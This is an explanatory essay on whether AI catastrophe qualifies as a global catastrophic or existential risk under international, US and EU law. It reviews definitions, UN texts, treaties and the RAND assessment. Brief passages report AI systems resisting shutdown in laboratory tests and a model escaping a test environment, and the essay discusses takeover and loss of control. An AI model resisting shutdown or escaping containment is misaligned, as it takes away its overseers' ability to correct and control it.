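# Whether AI-caused catastrophe counts as a global catastrophic or existential risk under international law

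## What are global catastrophic and existential risks, and when does a category become law?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of a collapse or loss from which humanity never recovers. Philosophers and risk researchers developed both terms in the 2000s and apply them to asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). A central worry about AI is that people could lose the ability to correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. International law, the rules that bind states in their dealings with one another, developed separately and has its own vocabulary. Whether an AI catastrophe counts as one of these risks in law therefore depends on both what researchers mean by the terms and whether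 states have attached any rule to them.

### How the terms developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the older term, "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly), and reserves "existential" for harms that are both global and terminal, meaning outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could recover from a world war fought with conventional weapons, or from a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, so Bostrom classed both as endurable. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would also fall outside the definition, because it would be terminal only for the cities it destroyed. A 2013 revision of the definition refers to "premature" extinction and to lost potential for "desirable" development. *Extinction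 of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses this revised version.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, conceded that it "lacks a sharp definition" and used it for anything that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They excluded an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, but included a pandemic that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion, even if some region escaped. They saw no need yet for a precise cut-off between the two. By this definition, global catastrophes are fairly common in history. Their examples include the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Existential risks are an especially severe subset.

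Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shifted the emphasis from death to lost prospects by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could be extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but in a form with little or no value. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord explains that his use of "humanity" leaves room for the value of other animals, the environment and any successors to our species.

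In the report *Our Common Agenda*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "global catastrophic or even existential risks" and called for an effort to define them better. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, responded with working definitions. It describes global catastrophic risks as events that could lead to disaster beyond the collective ability of governments and the private sector to control. These events could kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's future trajectory, but recovery would remain possible. Existential risks are events that could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The note adopts both definitions only for its own purposes. One of its seven authors worked for the disaster office, and the others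 came from research institutes, a university and an international science body.

Under these definitions, if recovery must be possible, extinction is not a global catastrophic risk, whereas Bostrom and Cirkovic had counted existential risks as a kind of global catastrophic risk. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review that the disaster office helped to commission as groundwork for the note, calls existential risks a subset but then adopts a working definition under which global catastrophic risks are less severe than existential ones. Researchers can work with this inconsistency, but a treaty drafter would have to resolve it, because a duty that covered only "global catastrophic risks" might no longer apply once a risk became existential.

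### What the thresholds mean in deaths

The 10% figure comes from a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on such risks. Stauffer and colleagues themselves call it arbitrary, a kind of shorthand for the scale researchers have in mind. In 2022 a group led by Luke Kemp proposed 25% instead, combined with severe disruption of critical systems such as food within a given period. Sundaram and Mani explain that the group wanted to set unprecedented catastrophes apart. It kept 10% as the threshold for "global decimation", a label that might fit the Black Death.

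The world had about 8.3 billion people in July 2026, according to *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026) from JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre. For COVID-19, the World Health Organization (WHO) report *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts reported deaths at 7.0 million and excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number past trends would predict, at 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023. The thresholds compare as follows.

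| Threshold | Deaths at today's population | Relative to COVID-19 excess deaths | Relative to reported COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10 million (0.12%) | 0.45 times | 1.4 times |
| 10% of humanity (Stauffer and colleagues) | 830 million | 38 times | 119 times |
| 25% of humanity (Kemp's group) | 2.1 billion | 94 times | 296 times |

On deaths alone, COVID-19 meets the 2008 threshold by excess deaths, but its reported deaths fall in the range that the definition leaves vague. Stauffer and colleagues wrote that a global catastrophic risk would have a toll or impacts at least 100 times larger than COVID-19's. A toll of 10% of the world's population would be that much larger than COVID-19's reported deaths, but only about 38 times WHO's estimate of excess deaths. The 10% threshold also excludes most of Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples. According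 to Sundaram and Mani, the 1918 influenza killed 5.4% of the people then alive, even on the highest estimate of 100 million dead.

The 10% definition also doesn't specify a period, a criticism that Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge. WHO estimates that 61 million people died of all causes in 2023. If 830 million people, about 10% of the world's population, died in a single year, that would be nearly fourteen times the normal toll. Spread over a century, the same number would be about 8 million deaths a year, close to what tobacco causes now. An event that altered humanity's trajectory would also qualify, whatever its death toll.

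For legal purposes, a bigger gap is that all these definitions describe how bad an outcome must be, but none sets a minimum probability. Bostrom and Cirkovic, who treat probability as one of three measures of a risk's severity, even include "subjective" risks, which exist only because of ignorance. Most experts believe that particle colliders cannot destroy the world, for example, but there is still a subjective risk to assess as long as anyone has grounds for uncertainty. Including such risks makes sense when choosing research topics, but if they triggered legal duties, those duties would cover almost any powerful technology.

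### Whether an existential risk requires extinction

The deepest disagreement is about the word "existential". ÓhÉigeartaigh, who reviews the possible causes of human extinction, considers existential risks only so far as they bear on extinction and sets aside what he calls more esoteric dystopian scenarios. Bostrom's original scheme was much broader. Of its four types, only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into a "posthuman" society of technologically enhanced beings. In a "shriek", such a society arises, but in a very narrow form. In a "whimper", it arises and then gradually loses nearly everything of value. Taken literally, this scheme means that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived on in peace but could never enhance itself. Sundaram and Mani connect this strand of Bostrom's work with transhumanism, the philosophical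 movement that favours such enhancement, and it is hard to imagine states writing that idea of catastrophe into a treaty.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) defends a broad definition without relying on that ideal. Extinction alone is too wide a test because humanity will die out eventually, so the term is limited to "premature" extinction. The test is also too narrow, because it leaves out other permanent losses. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. Technology might enable a totalitarian regime to rule the whole world permanently, and extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves argues that analysts worry about such outcomes for much the same reason they worry about extinction, and so need a term that covers both. She has some sympathy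 with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for cases in which nothing obviously ceases to exist, but keeps it for continuity with the literature. She also notes that, on some ethical views, early extinction is not enormously bad. People who hold those views may still consider permanent tyranny a catastrophe of the gravest kind.

Under a broad definition of existential catastrophe, nobody can be sure when the definition applies. Greaves gives the example of a global totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. An observer at the time would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but the regime might still fall. Philosophers can respond by redefining the catastrophe in terms of expected value, the average of possible outcomes weighted by their probability, but a court would have to decide, on evidence, whether a loss was irreversible. Extinction is far clearer, although a rule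 about it could only operate in advance, because nobody would be left to apply it afterwards. Stauffer and colleagues take a middle position. Their definition includes irreversible social collapse but seems to exclude a lasting worldwide dictatorship under which society kept functioning, which Ord treats as a central case.

Legal writers inherit these difficulties. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, an early proposal for a treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, Wilson takes both definitions from Bostrom and Cirkovic and calls "serious" damage somewhat ambiguous. Wilson then says that an existential risk must have a "terminal" intensity, and explains this as fatal. In the original, "terminal" also covered a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life, which Wilson's own definition includes a few lines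 earlier. The slip is harmless in an academic paper, but if it appeared in a treaty, states could argue for years over whether that explanation excluded every catastrophe that people survive.

### How international law is made

No world legislature exists to settle such an argument by statute. The standard list of sources of international law is in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. The first source is treaties, which are written agreements that generally bind only the states that consent to them. The second is customary international law, which consists of unwritten rules that bind states and arise from general practice they accept as law. A practice does not become custom through habit alone. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the court observed that states perform many acts of ceremony and protocol almost invariably,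 out of courtesy and with no sense of legal duty. The third source is general principles of law that national legal systems share, such as good faith.

Article 38 also lists court decisions and the writings of leading scholars, but only as "subsidiary means" of working out what the rules are. Scholars can therefore help show that a rule exists, but they cannot create one, even if they all adopt the 10% threshold.

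Much of what states say to each other about new technology is soft law, meaning declarations, guidelines and commitments that create no legal obligation. A state that ignores a declaration may face political consequences, but it does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Soft law can still lead to binding law. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding text, and states later turned most of its content into two binding treaties, the covenants of 1966. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that General Assembly resolutions can also provide evidence of an emerging customary rule, depending on their content and how states adopted them. The 2023 briefing note is not even soft law, because it records its authors' views and no commitment by any state.

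### A legal category at work

The "public health emergency of international concern" shows what changes when a description of danger becomes a legal category. The term is defined in the International Health Regulations, which WHO's member states adopted in 2005 and which bind nearly every country. The process starts in the state where an outbreak or other health event occurs. Its officials assess whether the event has a serious public health impact, is unusual or unexpected, poses a significant risk of international spread, or poses a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If any two of these four criteria apply, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours.

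WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is an emergency under the Regulations. The event must be extraordinary, endanger public health in other states through the spread of disease, and be one that may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General must consider the affected state's information, the scientific evidence, the risks to health and to international traffic, and the advice of a committee of experts. The committee's advice is not binding, and in July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although the committee had not reached a consensus.

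The declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening, quarantine or travel, which lapse after three months unless renewed. The Regulations define these as non-binding advice. States that go further and significantly interfere with international traffic must give WHO their reasons and the supporting evidence. These consequences are limited, as the response to COVID-19 showed. When Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January 2020, WHO recommended no restrictions on travel or trade, but many governments imposed them anyway.

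At that date the world had fewer than 10,000 confirmed cases and fewer than 200 deaths. No researcher would have called this a global catastrophe, but the Regulations did not require one, because their criteria concern features that officials can observe while there is still time to act. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that spread widely, overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption, or are at high risk of doing so. This tier has no death threshold and comes close to the UN briefing note's idea of a disaster beyond the collective capacity to control.

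The example supplies a test for other terms. A term is a legal category if it has a definition that someone can apply to facts, an authority entitled to apply it, and a legal consequence. The authority may be each state itself, since under customary law each state first judges its own obligations, and an international court can review that judgement only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. The consequence may be a duty, a liability or, as with WHO's recommendations, a power that nobody held before the declaration. The definitions of Stauffer and colleagues meet at most the first condition. Their note gives no one the power to declare that a global catastrophic risk exists, and such a declaration would change no state's obligations.

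## Have the United Nations or any treaty recognised AI as such a risk?

No treaty in force attaches duties to the term "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", for AI or any other danger. UN officials, expert panels and governments have warned of catastrophic or existential harm from AI, but almost always in non-binding texts. The closest legal term for an AI catastrophe is "disaster", which states have agreed to put into a treaty by the end of 2027.

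### The UN's list of hazards

The UN's nearest equivalent to an official list of dangers is the Hazard Information Profiles, which its disaster office (UNDRR) publishes with the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. In 2023, when the list had 302 entries, Stauffer and colleagues used it as the starting point for their briefing note. They asked specialists which hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and drew on 254 responses. After dropping hazards that fewer than five people had rated, they kept the ten with the highest agreement. One was international armed conflict, where 26 respondents saw potential for escalation and none disagreed. Respondents split 38 to 39 on flash floods, which did not make the ten. The other nine were volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear weapons and nuclear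 winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, the Internet of Things, and environmental damage from conflict.

AI could not be among the ten because the list apparently had no entry for it, a gap that respondents pointed out, as they did for climate change. The UNDRR publication therefore treats AI separately, as a "transformative process" that can create or worsen other hazards, for example by helping someone to engineer a pathogen. It also directly classifies AI as "an existential risk in and of itself". The survey lends this classification little support, because the publication reports no level of agreement about AI like the one for armed conflict, and the passage relies on earlier writing about AI risk.

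They hoped their findings would inform the next edition of the list. UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) cut the total to 281 hazards, still in eight types, and added material on monitoring and on how hazards combine. An entry in the list can influence what governments plan for, but it has no legal effect, so adding AI would not oblige any state to act. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) presents the profiles as a practical resource aligned with the Sendai Framework, the UN's voluntary plan for reducing disaster risk between 2015 and 2030.

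### What UN documents discuss and what treaties cover

Nuclear war has dominated UN discussion of existential risk. In a 2020 paper, whose abstract the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reproduces, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson reported finding 97 mentions of existential risks in the UN Digital Library, 67 of them about nuclear war. They inferred that the UN was paying too little attention to AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, and urged member states to press for action like that already under way on nuclear weapons and asteroids. Counting mentions is a crude way to measure attention, and this count predates most of the UN's work on AI, but it does show how recently AI entered the discussion.

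*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024, first published in 2019) mapped the international rules for each major hazard. It found that international law covered nuclear weapons and climate change, though usually without adequate enforcement, but largely or completely neglected catastrophic uses of AI. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or to look out for new ones.

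Rhodes and Kemp's review of AI covered cyberwarfare, lethal autonomous weapons and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can match or outperform people across most tasks. Cyberwarfare had a non-binding manual endorsed only by NATO members and an agreement among six states. An additional protocol could in principle bring autonomous weapons under an existing convention on conventional weapons, but the great powers showed little interest. No international rules governed the development of high-level machine intelligence, which left safety to the developers and outside researchers. A 2017 survey they cite found that only 15 of 45 projects to build such systems were directly involved in safety research.

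The map is out of date on AI institutions, but one pattern in it still holds. Treaties on catastrophic dangers regulate particular objects and activities, such as warheads, pathogens or emissions, regardless of how many people might die. Existing law therefore already covers some AI catastrophes. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing biological agents for non-peaceful purposes, and its parties have repeatedly affirmed that it applies to all relevant scientific advances, so a state that used AI to design a plague as a weapon would violate it. Detecting the violation would be harder, since the convention has no verification system and, by Rhodes and Kemp's account, a support unit of three people, while the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff.

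Binding rules are also not always necessary. Rhodes and Kemp judged that cooperation on detecting and deflecting asteroids worked well, even though space agencies and scientists did most of it without treaty obligations. Purely voluntary cooperation is less dependable for advanced AI because, unlike with asteroid impacts, governments and companies expect to gain from it and states may fear that a rival will develop it first.

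### Declarations by governments

In his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for better definitions of existential risk. In that passage he named nuclear weapons, climate change and diseases that spread from animals, but he referred to technology only in general terms and did not single out AI. The report's proposals were not binding on member states.

Governments themselves adopted similar language in the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly approved without a vote in September 2024. They declare in its opening paragraphs that the world faces "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many of them caused by human choices. The Pact later identifies nuclear war as a possible existential threat to humanity, but makes no such statement about AI. The Global Digital Compact, an annex that deals with AI at length, acknowledges that emerging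 technologies create new risks for humanity, some of them not yet fully known. States may have had AI in mind as an existential risk, but this has to be inferred from these passages. The Pact is in any case a non-binding General Assembly resolution.

The Bletchley Declaration is more explicit about AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it with the European Union at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and listed problems of control among the possible causes. They did not call the risk existential or set a threshold, and they promised only to cooperate. The summit also led to a series of scientific assessments. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and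 had an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative.

Within fifteen months of the Bletchley summit, its signatories no longer agreed on a common text or a common view of catastrophic risk. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said that an AI system's ability to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and that they would work on thresholds for such risks. China did not sign that statement. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

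The United States and China moved closer on AI in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed it in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

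Spoken commitments can bind a state. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its president's and ministers' public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked for an intention to be bound, and France had announced a specific course of conduct. "Guardrails" with no stated content fall far short of that standard, and accounts of the Shenzhen talks differ even on whether they covered all AI or only military decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi were more precise earlier, in Lima in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But that is still a political statement, and it addresses only one route to catastrophe.

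### The UN's scientists and its rights chief

In 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts to assess AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which issued its preliminary report in July 2026. The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The two main reasons it gives are that AI may enable inexperienced people to do serious damage, for instance with cyberattacks or biotechnology, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control over highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. At the report's launch, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase (United Nations, 2026).

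The panel is more cautious about particular scenarios. It says the extent to which AI could help people intentionally create pandemics is poorly understood. It also doesn't define "catastrophic" or estimate the likelihood of a catastrophic outcome, so its findings cannot show whether AI meets the 10% threshold or any other.

The General Assembly gave the panel a narrow legal role, limiting it to non-military matters and asking it to inform policy without prescribing it. The experts serve in a personal capacity, with a disclaimer that they do not speak for the UN or any government. They present the report as a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. The panel's findings feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for states that first met in Geneva in July 2026. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* lists the next meeting for May 2027 in New York. The panel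 cannot make rules for states, but states could use the dialogue to negotiate them.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, went further than the panel in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) quotes him as sharing "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He called for agreed red lines and independent verification but did not explain what kind of catastrophe he meant. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* quotes a spokeswoman for his office as saying that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Most of these harms, though grave, would not be existential in the researchers' sense, because societies can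 repair a power grid and restore an elected government.

A week later Türk used the word even more loosely. His open letter described the race to build more powerful AI as a step towards "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that the letter also warned of "irreversible change", which is closer to the researchers' definition. The statements leave it unclear whether Türk meant extinction, permanent damage or a broad threat to human rights, which a court would need to settle but an official making an appeal does not.

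Türk also came closer to making a legal claim in the letter, writing that the few states hosting leading AI companies have a "particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable. If this obligation is legal, it must come from human rights law, because the High Commissioner has no power to create one. His office had published a report on states' human rights obligations regarding AI in June 2026. It treats due diligence as the foundation of those obligations, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Such obligations would apply to a dangerous AI system whether or not anyone called the risk existential. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes that the Human Rights Council, where Türk gave his speech, cannot bind states either, and that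 governments had not agreed the binding red lines that more than 200 public figures had asked them to adopt by the end of 2026.

### A treaty on AI and a treaty on disasters

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted the Framework Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. States outside Europe may also join it. The convention requires parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of how severe and probable the effects are. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses it regards as incompatible with those values. The convention's legal tests do not use the terms "catastrophic" or "existential". A system that could kill millions would surely count as a risk to human rights, so the convention covers it in principle, but has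 no separate category for the largest risks.

The convention doesn't apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exception is important because a system could escape control before its developer releases it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the open-source platform Hugging Face. A party could argue that the convention covers tests that could lead to such an escape, but the text also leaves room for the opposite argument. Each party can also choose how to address risks from private companies.

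The draft treaty on disasters may fit better, although it was not written with AI in mind. In 2016 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, completed draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided that states would turn them into a legally binding instrument by the end of 2027. States can change the definition of disaster and the duties until they settle the final text.

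The Commission defined a disaster as a "calamitous event or series of events" that results in widespread loss of life, great human suffering and distress, mass displacement, or large-scale material or environmental damage, and that seriously disrupts the functioning of society. The cause can be natural or human-made. If an AI system shut down power grids across several countries and thousands of people died, that would be a disaster under this definition, and so would an epidemic from a pathogen that someone designed with AI. The definition would apply whether the system had malfunctioned, escaped control or followed a criminal's instructions.

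Some AI catastrophes would fall outside the draft's definition of a disaster. The Commission explained in its commentary that the word "calamitous" sets a threshold meant to exclude political and economic crises, even when they undermine the functioning of society. A lasting dictatorship that relied on AI surveillance would probably not qualify, nor would a gradual transfer of decisions to machines that left people powerless but physically unharmed. Many philosophers would call either outcome existential if it were permanent. The draft also does not apply to the extent that the law of armed conflict governs the response to a disaster, which limits its use if the catastrophe begins as a war.

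The threshold is far below 10% of humanity, so the treaty would not single out global catastrophes. Unlike "global catastrophic risk", however, "disaster" would be a legal category, because each state could apply the definition and legal duties would follow. A state struck by a disaster would have to protect the people on its territory, and seek outside help if the disaster manifestly exceeded its own capacity. Most of these duties arise after the event, too late to help against extinction. The exception is that every state would have to reduce the risk of disasters through appropriate measures, including legislation. Read broadly, this duty could require a government to regulate AI systems capable of causing a disaster. The wording does not limit the duty to disasters at home, but most of the draft concerns the state where a disaster strikes. States with large AI industries would have good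 reason to argue that the duty covers only disasters on their own territory.

### Whether these statements amount to customary law

The table sets out the texts that someone might cite as evidence of a customary rule on catastrophic AI risk.

| Text | Who issued it | Wording on AI | Binding on states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing note (2023) | Seven authors, for the UN disaster office | "existential risk" | No |
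| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No |
| Pact for the Future (2024) | UN General Assembly | New risks for humanity | No |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Council of Europe | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Only on states that ratify it |
| Preliminary report (2026) | UN scientific panel | "catastrophic outcomes" | No |
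| Speech and letter (September 2026) | Volker Türk | "existential risk" | No |
| Statements after Shenzhen (November 2026) | US and Chinese governments | Guardrails, human control | No |
| Draft disaster treaty | States, from a UN expert draft | AI not mentioned | Not yet |

The word "existential" comes from individual authors and officials, who cannot create customary international law. Only the conduct and statements of states count directly towards it, apart from a limited role for international organisations. The International Law Commission specified in 2018 that the practice must be sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent. Diplomatic statements can count as practice, so the texts by governments have some relevance.

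They do not amount to a widespread and consistent practice. According to figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The court said in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases that the practice of states whose interests are specially affected is particularly important. For advanced AI, these surely include the United States and China, which the panel estimates have 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. Both signed at Bletchley, but only one of them signed at each of the Seoul and Paris summits. Human control is the one principle that both have recently endorsed, and they have not settled which decisions it covers.

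A more basic obstacle is the lack of legal conviction. Customary international law requires a belief about what the law demands, but governments that say AI could be catastrophic are expressing a belief about what might happen. The International Court of Justice made a similar distinction in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It accepted that a series of General Assembly resolutions condemning their use showed "deep concern", but found that they did not establish a legal prohibition, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The AI texts are weaker evidence than those resolutions, since most of them do not say that any conduct is illegal. An earlier United Nations text on AI governance says that compliance with existing norms "often rests on voluntarism", which suggests that it is often a matter of choice rather than legal duty.

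Neither the Pact nor the Bletchley Declaration sets out what states may and may not do about AI catastrophe, as a new rule of customary law would require. Outer space is a possible precedent for forming such a rule quickly. In 1963, six years after the first satellite, the General Assembly unanimously declared legal principles that set out what states could and could not do there, including a ban on claims of national sovereignty. The lawyer Bin Cheng argued in 1965 that such resolutions could in theory create "instant" customary law, without a long period of practice, if states agreed that the rules were already binding. Many lawyers reject the idea, and even on Cheng's view states must accept a definite rule as law.

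A court would not create new legal duties just by calling a risk "existential". In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice described an "existential problem of planetary proportions", but it derived states' duties from climate treaties, human rights law and the customary duty to prevent environmental harm, and did not treat "existential" as a separate legal category with its own duties.

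The declarations could still matter as evidence in a dispute under other rules. How much care a state must take to prevent harm often depends on what it knew or should have known, and a government that signed the Bletchley Declaration would struggle to claim that catastrophic harm from AI was unforeseeable. National legislation can also be evidence of custom, and it indicates better than summit statements do what governments are prepared to make compulsory.

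## How do national and European laws define catastrophic AI risk?

Laws on catastrophic risk differ greatly in whom they bind and how much harm they treat as catastrophic. US federal law defines both "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", but the terms create duties only for government officials. The European Union, California and New York impose duties on the companies that build AI. California and New York set far lower thresholds for harm than researchers do, and the EU sets no figure.

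### The US act of 2022

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence law. The U.S. Code defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress chose the narrow meaning of "existential", which excludes a permanent world dictatorship, although such a regime might still count as a setback to civilisation. The second definition does not require that recovery be possible, so extinction falls under both terms, and the act avoids the gap that the UN briefing note left between them. The act sets no minimum death toll or probability for either kind of risk.

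The act also gives examples of "global catastrophic and existential threats": severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from "emerging technologies". The examples do not include AI by name. The definition of a threat is looser than the two definitions of risk because it covers threats that could destroy critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems vital to the United States. A cyberattack that could wreck the American power grid might therefore be a "global" threat even if it affected no other country. An earlier Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), tied threats to worldwide harm or extinction.

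The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government and send Congress a report that includes expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of catastrophe over the next 30 years. The first report was due in December 2023, and later ones are due every ten years. The Secretary must also add an annex to each federal emergency plan with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe. Planners have to assume that infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments barely function and that the military cannot help much. FEMA must test this strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex, but the act sets no deadline for the annex.

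"Global catastrophic risk" is a legal category in the United States because U.S. law gives it a definition, an authority and a consequence. The consequence is modest, however. Under the U.S. Code, the act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and it imposes no duties on AI developers.

### How the RAND assessment treated AI

The government commissioned the assessment from RAND, a research organisation that runs a federally funded centre for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible". Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) did not consider it feasible to make their own estimate for AI. They took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology mainly under pandemics.

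They describe AI as an amplifier of other dangers, since it has no physical effect of its own comparable to an impact or an explosion. A malicious person could use it to plan an attack, or it could steer important systems in ways nobody intended. In one of their nuclear examples, an AI system wrongly reports an incoming strike and a leader orders retaliation. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain", by which they mean that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models, the probabilities or the value of different outcomes. They find "no compelling evidence" that a takeover leaving humanity powerless could happen within 30 years.

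Willis and colleagues put the annual probability of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2% over the act's 30-year period. For AI, they could report only surveys of opinion. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The two percentages are not really comparable, because the AI estimate covers no fixed period and has no equivalent of the geological record to support it.

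It was reasonable not to invent a number. But the finding about takeover is weaker than it sounds, because the assessment acknowledges that there was little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. The lack of evidence in 2024 did not show that the risk was low, and some AI systems have since resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. The act does not require officials to give Congress another assessment until December 2033. The 2024 assessment also gives emergency planners little guidance on AI. It lists ways to improve response and recovery for the other five hazards, but marks this category "not applicable" for AI because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain.

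Congress has not turned the assessment into rules for developers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, the kind of power that the 2022 act withheld. By September, Congress was still far from a consensus and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

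### The EU's "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it includes many harms well short of catastrophe.

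The EU AI Act places duties on providers of models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, including any that lead to even one death. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

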